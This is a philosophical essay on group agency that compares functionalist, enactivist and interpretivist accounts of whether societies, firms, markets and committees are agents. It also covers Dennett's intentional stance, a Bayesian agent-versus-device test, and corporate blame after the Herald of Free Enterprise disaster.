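A 2023 article in *Inquiry* argues that an entire society can be an agent. Defenders of group agency have mostly discussed states and corporations, which have formal structures, while this article discusses much more loosely organised groups. One example is a society that adapts to a pandemic and slows the spread of infection. Its members needn't share that goal. Someone who cares only about profit may help the society achieve it by starting to sell protective equipment at a high price.

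The article considers three objections. The society's goals may seem redundant, since everything about it depends on its members. It may also seem to lack control over its own behaviour, since people and firms carry out all of it. Finally, it may be useful to speak as if a society had ends even though it has none.

The replies draw on functionalism, the view that a system should be judged by what it does. For a functionalist, a society's goal isn't redundant if it explains why infections would have fallen even if different people had taken different precautions, just as the water's temperature explained the cracked flask. Indirect control isn't a special problem for societies either, since a person controls her body through the organised activity of her neurons without directing them one by one. And if something in a society functions in every way as a goal, a functionalist counts it as a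 real one.

These replies make room for a society to be an agent, but they don't show that any society has the right organisation. A simple example shows how a society can appear to pursue an end. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, and people reduce their contacts as cases rise. With I new cases a day per 100,000 people, contacts fall to a fraction 1 − I/60 of their normal level, so each infected person infects

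3(1 − I/60)

others. This number is above 1 when there are fewer than 40 cases and below 1 when there are more. If we ignore immunity and delays, cases settle at 40. If a new variant would infect four people instead of three, everyone becomes more careful and cases settle at 45. From a distance, society seems determined to keep infections near that level.

Now suppose people become half as cautious, so that contacts fall only to 1 − I/120 of normal. With the original virus, cases settle at 80 instead of 40. Nobody aimed at either number, and the supposed target doubled because individuals became less cautious. Like the function that traffic minimises, this target is an as-if objective that follows from what individuals want.

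The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data from 2020 to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different restrictions. Consumer traffic had fallen by 60 percentage points, and they attributed only 7 of those points to legal restrictions. This suggests that private fears can explain much of the adjustment, though it doesn't rule out that society also had a goal of its own.

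Many societies also have governments. Pogge (2011), in *Is it legitimate to talk about "society" as an agent*, says a society can act when it has a widely recognised decision-making procedure, as when Danish society doesn't recognise polygamous marriages. A government that sets a limit on infections and tightens the rules whenever cases exceed it could keep the same limit even as people become less afraid. But Pettit already counts states as agents, so this example wouldn't support the claim about loosely organised societies.

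It's also difficult to accept the claim about societies without accepting the same claim about the economy. The *Inquiry* article uses the economy to illustrate how causes can work at several levels and adds, fairly, that the illustration doesn't depend on the economy being an agent or having ends. But the profit-seeking seller of protective equipment responds to a shortage exactly as Hayek's tin users did. If her sales are part of a society's pursuit of an end, a functionalist needs a reason not to treat the tin market's adjustment the same way.

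One possible reason is that a market has no stable goal, since the quantity it maximises changes with who owns what. Someone who thinks societies are agents could require an agent's goals to stay the same while its members' aims and possessions change. That would exclude most markets, but also the society whose tolerance of infection depended on how frightened people were.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that a group can have an ability even if it isn't an agent, and this weaker claim may be enough for many purposes. People who could together slow an epidemic may be such a group. But she denies that large groups of this kind, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon, can have obligations.

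### Processes that keep one another going

Functionalists ask what a system's states do, whereas enactivists start from the living cell and ask how a system keeps itself in existence. Rust (2023) argues that if some institutions are agents, they have the minimal agency that enactivists look for in all living things, not the full intentional agency of people.

Lewis-Martin applies the enactivist approach to groups in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (2022), arguing that a group must be an individual before it can be an agent. The paper sets two conditions for being an individual. The group's processes must sustain one another in a loop, as when A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. Each process must also run down without the others. A plant's roots, stem and leaves meet both conditions. The sun sustains the plant but isn't part of it, because the plant doesn't sustain the sun.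 A crystal fails the second condition because it lasts without doing anything.

To count as an agent, a system that meets these conditions must also act on its surroundings according to its own norms. These norms don't require beliefs, and survival is enough of a goal. Lewis-Martin therefore treats plants as agents, while Pettit denies that his sunflower is one. The kitchen robot is an agent for Pettit but not for Lewis-Martin, because its wheels and gripper don't keep each other in existence and so it isn't an individual in Lewis-Martin's sense.

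They agree about an ordinary firm. A ferry company's sailings bring in fares, the fares pay crews and mechanics, and their work keeps the boats sailing. If any of these stops, the others soon will. In Lewis-Martin's example, John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John is injured, Jane can carry on, so they aren't a group agent. If they start a company in which he finds customers and she paints, each job depends on the other, and new people can take over either one.

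Lewis-Martin and Pettit might no longer agree about the ferry company if it replaced its staff with machines. Lewis-Martin counts machines and software as parts of a group, and holds that a group could in principle have no human members. Pettit's group agents depend on people who knowingly play their roles, so a fully automated ferry company would have to be some other kind of agent.

A reading group fails Lewis-Martin's criterion, presumably because its members can go on reading without one another. But the result depends on which processes we count. Reading gives the members something to discuss, and the next discussion gives them a reason to finish the book, so the two may well sustain each other. Pettit would ask how the group chooses its books. If it votes, and members read books they voted against, it resembles the sailing club, but if everyone just turns up with the same novel, it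 has performed a joint action.

| Group | Lewis-Martin's verdict | Pettit's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Agent | Agent |
| Human chain on a beach | Agent, for as long as it lasts | Joint action only |
| Reading group | Not an agent | Depends on whether it can make binding decisions |
| Market | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Lewis-Martin counts the human chain as an agent because every person in it depends on the others, and argues that requiring a group to last for any particular time is arbitrary. But Pettit's case against the chain doesn't depend on how long it lasts, and the mutual support among its members leaves his question about the cliff unanswered.

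The market is a harder case for Lewis-Martin than the table suggests. The article treats talk of what the market demands as shorthand for what people in it do. Yet farmers sell wheat to millers, millers sell flour to bakers, and bakers sell bread to farmers. Each business sustains the next and would fail without the others, so the market seems to meet both conditions for being an individual. Lewis-Martin could argue that it isn't an agent because it has no norms of its own. But that would exclude the market because it doesn't pursue anything, which is also Pettit's reason.

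## Is successful prediction enough to make a group an agent?

Pettit and Lewis-Martin both look for a feature of the group itself, either acquiescence in decisions or processes that sustain one another. On a rival approach, all it takes for a group to be an agent is that an observer can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as one. The idea comes from Dennett, who developed it to explain what it is for a person, an animal or a machine to have beliefs.

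### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The first is the physical stance, in which we work out its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. The second is the design stance, in which we assume that it will do what its makers intended. Most people can use the design stance to tell when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. They would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

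When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We first assume it has the beliefs it ought to have, which are mainly truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. We then assume it has the desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to satisfy them. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can expect it not to take her knight because it would lose a rook by doing so, even if she has never seen its program.

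Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, and that nothing inside its head could show otherwise. He still regards belief as objective, because the predictions either come true or they don't.

The strategy applies very widely. Dennett recalls an electrician who told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett also imagines treating a lectern as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

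Dennett rules out the lectern because the observer already knew that it wouldn't move and chose beliefs and desires for it that fit. The intentional stance has to give the observer new predictions. Some claims about groups fail this requirement, such as the suggestion that a market under a price cap aims to ration goods in one way or another.

### What the Martians miss

Dennett argues that talk of beliefs is more than a convenience for people who don't know enough physics, because someone could predict everything from physics and still miss a real pattern. He imagines Martians who watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. They could still fail to notice that countless other movements and sounds, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market.

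The argument resembles List and Menzies's later work on causes that have the same effect however they are realised. It supports attributing an intention to the broker, but not to the market that receives his order.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description is shorter than a complete listing of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is six pictures of 900 dots each, in which black squares alternate with white ones. A program had changed some of the dots at random, from 1 per cent in the clearest picture to 50 per cent in the worst. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. When few dots have changed, it is shorter to describe the squares and then list only the dots that don't fit.

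If the program changes each dot with probability q, the best possible code needs on average

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)]

bits to identify the dots that don't fit.

| Share of dots changed | Bits needed to list the exceptions | Bits saved, before describing the squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

So a pattern can be real even when a quarter of the data doesn't fit it. Likewise, a party can have a recognisable policy that some of its members ignore.

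Road traffic shows that a group can follow a real pattern without being an agent. The Beckmann function summarises thousands of drivers' choices in one formula. But an observer could predict the same flows, with an equally short description, by supposing that each driver wants to save time. She gains nothing by attributing a goal to the traffic as a whole, so Dennett's reason for dismissing the lectern applies here too. On this reading, a group passes Dennett's test only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than its members' own aims and circumstances do, which makes the test much closer to Pettit's than it first appears.

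### Organisations as believers

Tollefsen's 2002 article *Organizations as True Believers* applied Dennett's theory to organisations. *Groups as Agents* (Tollefsen 2015) defends the view that some groups are agents and deserve to be held morally accountable. People say that Google intends to develop an automated car, or that the US government believes Syria has used chemical weapons. Such statements help them anticipate what the organisation will do. When petrol prices rise, an observer may be able to predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond without knowing anything about individual managers.

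Tollefsen holds that something is an intentional agent if we can make sense of its behaviour in terms of ordinary psychology, a view philosophers call interpretivism. On this view, we don't examine a colleague's brain before deciding that she wants a coffee, so we shouldn't demand more evidence before deciding what an organisation wants. Its beliefs and desires are dispositions of the whole organisation and don't have to correspond to anything inside it.

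Treating an organisation as an agent can predict its behaviour better on some issues than on others. In early 2019, it predicted the Conservatives' behaviour better on staying in office than on Brexit. Where firms behave predictably, competition may be part of the reason.

Critics worry more that interpretivism counts too many groups as agents. Strohmaier (2019) points out in *Two theories of group agency* that we could roughly predict humanity's behaviour by supposing it intends to warm the planet. List and Pettit can exclude humanity because they require an agent's attitudes to follow the facts, fit together and lead to action. Closing coal plants, for example, conflicts with the supposed intention. But occasional conflicts can't be decisive, since a person who wants to save money also sometimes wastes it.

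Tollefsen adds that an agent must produce language we can interpret, a requirement she takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. This excludes humanity, markets and most crowds. It also excludes honeybee swarms, which suggests that the requirement applies only to agents we can talk to, not to all agents.

### What functionalists look for inside

Functionalists think a belief is a state that plays a certain role. They can describe that role without using the word "belief", as in this simplified example from Strohmaier: there is a state that responds to evidence of rain and, together with other states, leads to carrying an umbrella. A complete theory would define all beliefs and desires at once in this way, by their relations to evidence, behaviour and each other. Philosophers call such a definition a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.

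The definition doesn't require the state to be in a brain. A ferry company might keep a list of unsafe boats, which inspectors update when they find a crack. Because the company aims to avoid accidents, it keeps the listed boats in port. For a functionalist, the list could be part of what realises the company's belief that these boats are unsafe. Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein have both defended functionalist accounts of group agency.

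The philosopher Ned Block used groups to argue against functionalism in 1978. He imagined the people of China linked by radio, each doing the job of one neuron, so that together they controlled a body. He thought it absurd that this arrangement would have a mind. In 1986, D. H. M. Brooks accepted the kind of conclusion Block rejected, arguing that a city could be the functional equivalent of a brain.

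Functionalists and interpretivists disagree about Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example. In it, a human body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it by radio so skilfully that it behaves like anyone else. Neighbours could predict it from the intentional stance as well as they predict each other. An interpretivist seems forced to call the body an agent, while a functionalist can look inside and find that it's a puppet. Bruno Mölder, who defends interpretivism, answers that ordinary psychology doesn't apply to things with empty heads, but he thereby concedes that successful prediction isn't enough.

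### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier designed an example to separate the two theories that doesn't involve puppets or Martians. A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, and the same five people are drawn for both the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. Most philosophers of groups accept that these are still two committees, since each has its own duties.

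Suppose the teaching committee, which has the same five members as another committee, decides to hide alarm clocks that will disrupt lectures. An observer who sees the five people buying and hiding clocks can't tell from this behaviour which committee intended the prank. The members know because they remember the meeting. But their discussion happened inside the committee, just as a neuron's activity happens inside a head, so an interpretivist who looks only at outward behaviour can't appeal to it.

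The interpretivist can reply that the committees are disposed to answer questions. If the head of department asked who was responsible, the teaching committee would admit it. Strohmaier therefore changes the example so that each committee can end itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members toss a coin to decide whether each committee will intend to end itself or the other one. The committees form their intentions, and both immediately cease to exist. Nobody could have learned what each committee would intend by asking beforehand, and no committee is left to ask afterwards, yet all five members know which committee intended what.

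This final version is less convincing than the prank because it relies on a strange rule under which an intention takes effect without anyone doing anything. An interpretivist could also reasonably say that it doesn't matter which committee ended which. The prank only requires something common. Three companies may share the same directors and office, and to find out which of them meant to buy a building, a lawyer reads the minutes. She would think it odd to be told that the minutes were irrelevant to what the company intended.

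It is unclear whether List and Pettit can consistently combine the two theories. They adopt Dennett's intentional stance and write that a system's "performance itself should dictate" the attitudes we ascribe to it, but they also call themselves functionalists. Strohmaier reconciles these statements by taking their functionalism in a broad sense that doesn't require any particular inner states. But Pettit then loses his grounds for denying that the remote-controlled puppet and the look-up table are agents, because their performance matches the kitchen robot's.

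Pettit could say that they would perform differently if conditions changed enough, for instance if someone with other aims took over the puppet's controls. But we have to know how the puppet works to decide whether a new operator is a change in the puppet or in its surroundings. His view seems most consistent if successful prediction is only evidence of agency, and a group is an agent because of the organisation that produces its behaviour.

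As a compromise, Corver (2025) keeps the idea that we ascribe beliefs by interpreting, but argues in *Explaining collective agency* that the main evidence should be the beliefs and intentions of the members who take part in a group's internal processes. This fits how people investigate companies, but it gives up one attraction of Tollefsen's view, that an observer could ignore the managers.

### Metaphors and fictions

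Someone can accept that treating a company as an agent helps predict what it will do and still deny that it is one. Pettit replied to three versions of this view in his 2014 paper *Group Agents Are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*.

Quinton's version treats talk of a group's beliefs as a metaphor for what most members believe. But the party that voted issue by issue on its budget could end up committed to spending cuts that most of its members opposed, so a statement about its policy can't just be another way of stating the majority's view.

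Hobbes thought that a multitude becomes one person when somebody represents it, and that the unity belongs to the representative. On this second version, the agency we attribute to a group belongs to its spokesperson. That may be true of a group whose spokesperson decides everything, but a company whose directors vote can announce a plan that its spokesperson opposes and had no part in making. Hobbes also allowed an assembly to represent a multitude by majority vote, apparently without noticing that majority votes can contradict one another.

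The third version holds that a good theory of society doesn't need group agents. Alexander and Morley (2021) support it in detail in *Accounting for groups*. As they reconstruct List and Pettit's argument, most groups have members with differing opinions and need to be consistent. Because of the impossibility theorem, these groups must either treat members unequally or stop deciding each issue purely by members' views on that issue. List and Pettit take groups that choose the second option to be agents whose behaviour we can't trace to individuals.

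Alexander and Morley reject this last step, arguing that even when a group decides one question in light of another, we may still be able to explain its decision by what each member said and why. They studied how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments, and found that it could violate each of List and Pettit's conditions in ways that individuals' behaviour readily explained. They conclude that anyone who believes in irreducible group agents must now show that real groups are agents of this kind.

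Alexander and Morley's criticism is strong against the claim that no explanation in terms of individuals is possible. But List and Pettit describe the group's autonomy as epistemological, meaning that it concerns what we can practically know and explain. Alexander and Morley find this interpretation uninteresting, but this kind of autonomy matters a great deal to the island school, which has to decide whether to rely on the ferry company's promise and can't interview the directors. Explaining an individual's vote may also require mentioning what the group has already decided, as when one faction of the party voted for cuts to protect a published pledge.

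Moen's doubts about the predictive value of group agency, which arose from strategic voting, point to a similar conclusion. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) challenges List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, goes further and would remove group agents from our account of the world. The paper relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of how human cooperation evolved. Chimpanzees coordinate their positions when they hunt monkeys, but Tomasello thinks each wants the prey for itself, since the strongest animal usually takes most of it. In his account, early humans learned to pursue a shared goal, such as catching a particular antelope. Much later, in larger groups, they learned to follow norms that they could expect strangers to know too. Spiegel argues that we can explain all of this by individuals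 synchronising their intentions, without adding a further entity called "Russia" or "the UN".

This account fits the antelope hunters and the crowd in St Pauls. To cover the sailing club, Spiegel would treat the decision to sell the boat as the result of a voting rule among people who all want to belong. This describes the same facts as Pettit's account, including the secretary's willingness to do something she voted against. The two accounts still differ on whether the club exists as something in addition to its members, but this difference doesn't affect any prediction about the boat.

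At the other extreme, Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, argues that groups are agents because they do things no individual can do, such as playing a string quartet or passing a law. But by this argument stampeding crowds and crashing markets would also be agents, since one person can't make up a stampede or a market crash. Stoutland's better example is a company whose sales target is a compromise that none of its managers wanted. The staff will work towards the target anyway, so an observer who knew only what each manager wanted would predict the wrong target.

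### Agent or device?

Dennett didn't say exactly how much better the intentional stance has to predict. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the question into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A device description specifies how a system responds to each input, and an agent description specifies a goal and supposes that the system mostly takes the best available action. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the system's actual behaviour, then

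P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)].

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour under agent descriptions, averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the corresponding probability under device descriptions. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the system assumed equally likely to be an agent or a device before any observations.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on what is in front of it and its last move, while an agent heads for a balloon. Lower numbers in the table mean better predictions.

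| What the triangle does | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

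The last row calls for caution, because neither description predicts random movement well. The calculation assumes that one of them is right, so it favors the one with the slightly smaller error. Another trial shows that the result also depends on what an agent is allowed to do. When the triangle abandoned one balloon for another, a description that let agents change goals scored 30.30, against the device description's 64.49 (lower scores are better). A description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14 and would have lost to the device description. A party that changes its policy could likewise look mechanical if agents are described as having only one fixed goal.

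An invented example shows how the test might work for a group. A residents' association in a riverside town has one lorry of sandbags, which it sends to one of four streets on stormy nights. It may be pursuing a goal, sending the lorry wherever flooding would do most damage, or following a routine, always sending it to Mill Street. Suppose that either description is right about the lorry's destination 90 per cent of the time, with the other 10 per cent split equally among the other three streets.

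Mill Street is in most danger on the first 20 nights, and the lorry goes there every time. Both descriptions predict this equally well, so the observer learns nothing about which is right. On the next night Station Road is in most danger, and the lorry goes there instead. The probability of that trip is 0.9 under the goal description and 1/30 under the routine description, so the odds in favour of the goal description rise by a factor of 27.

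| Observations | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nights with the danger in Mill Street | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| One further night when the danger moves and the lorry follows | 96.4% | 75% | 21.4% |
| Two such nights | 99.9% | 98.8% | 88.0% |

A sceptic and a believer can therefore reasonably disagree about the same 21 nights, but a few more informative nights would bring them to agree. One night with a change in circumstances is better evidence than any number of nights without one. This is why Pettit insists on variation. He gives no threshold, but this reasoning provides a degree of confidence instead.

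More evidence of the same kind doesn't help if the observer has left out a good alternative. Suppose each street has a flood alarm and the association sends the lorry wherever an alarm rings. If the alarms have always been right, this routine predicts everything the goal does. An observer who starts with equal confidence in all three descriptions will put only 50 per cent on the goal after the two informative nights, not 99.9 per cent. To tell the routine from the goal, she needs a night when the alarm rings in the wrong street. If the lorry goes to the flooded street anyway, her confidence in the goal rises to 96.4 per cent.

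Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar problem in choosing priors. One standard method gives a description of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter descriptions get more weight. But a device's program can include a general planning method and a goal, so an agent description can be shorter than the equivalent device description by at most the fixed length of that method. If the prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run, device descriptions may get so little weight that everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of goals. An observer who has to adjust the penalties to get sensible results is relying partly on her earlier opinion of what is an agent.

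The test also can't distinguish a group's goal from its members' goals. If everyone in the town wants the worst-hit street protected and helps to drive the lorry there, the association will behave as though it had that goal itself. To tell the difference, the observer would have to see a night when most volunteers preferred one street but the association's procedure selected another.

### Seeing purpose in triangles

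People see a purpose before they have such evidence. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a door. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from each other.

In 1999, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres extended the experiment to groups in *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups*. They replaced each moving object with a cluster of smaller ones that moved together, and compared these clusters with others that didn't move in a structured way. Under the most favourable conditions, viewers attributed goals to the groups as readily as to single objects.

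People's readiness to see purpose is weak evidence that anything has a goal, because they see it just as readily when nothing does. If 97 per cent of viewers see purpose in triangles that have none, and about as many would see it in real agents, a viewer's report hardly changes the probability that the thing has a goal. The purpose behind the shapes' movements belonged to the film-makers, who are in the same position as the puppet's operator. Viewers also see only one fixed film, so they can't find out what the triangle would have done if the door had been locked. Market commentary has a similar effect on investors when it describes an index as climbing.

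People are somewhat more selective in ordinary speech than these films suggest. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported in 2008 that people find it natural to say that a corporation intends or wants something, but odd to say that it feels upset. Tallant and Pouryousefi, in *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, base an argument for real corporate agents on the fact that people talk and behave as if they trust corporations. Theories of trust generally require whoever we trust to be a moral agent.

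Customers' trust in a firm is better evidence of agency than a reaction to a film, since customers can discover that they were wrong to trust the firm. But it doesn't establish that the firm is an agent. Some apparent trust may be only reliance, like a driver's reliance on a bridge, and some may be trust in the people who run the firm.

### Blame and remedy

Whether a group is an agent matters most when something has gone wrong. List and Pettit hold that a group agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and controls what it does. A firm can often meet these conditions, but a market fails the first because it faces no choice.

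Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, argues that some corporations act from their own reasons. The argument responds to the objection that corporations have no free will and are controlled by outside forces. It is plausible for a company that can revise its plans, but less so for a subsidiary that does whatever its owner orders.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows why it matters whether a group is an agent. In March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator on the bridge to show that they were open. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because English law required them to prove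 the guilt of someone senior enough to count as the company's controlling mind, and they couldn't.

Pettit has used this case to argue that blaming only individuals can leave some of the responsibility unassigned, because each person may have a partial excuse even though the company's way of working made an accident likely. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, British courts now ask whether the way a company organised its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. A failure by senior management must also have been a substantial part of the breach. A court that convicts a company can fine it, order it to correct the fault and make it publicise the conviction.

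Lawmakers could have passed the Act without deciding whether companies have minds. Even Moen accepts that it may be right to hold some groups responsible. But the remedies depend on how companies work. An order to fit warning lights, for example, is useful only if the company can turn it into instructions that its staff will follow, including staff who think the lights are a waste of money.

Blaming a group can also shield its members from blame. Adam Waytz and Liane Young found in 2012 that the more mind people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its members. A manager who ignored requests for a warning light could benefit if the public directed all its anger at the company. Pettit's view does not excuse her, since a group agent acts only through people who can still refuse to take part.

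If a group isn't an agent, a remedy has to change what its members do or the conditions they face. When forced sales by pension funds deepened the fall in British government bond prices in 2022, regulators could require those funds to hold more cash in reserve. They couldn't have fined the bond market or ordered it to correct its procedures, because no one could have accepted either on its behalf.
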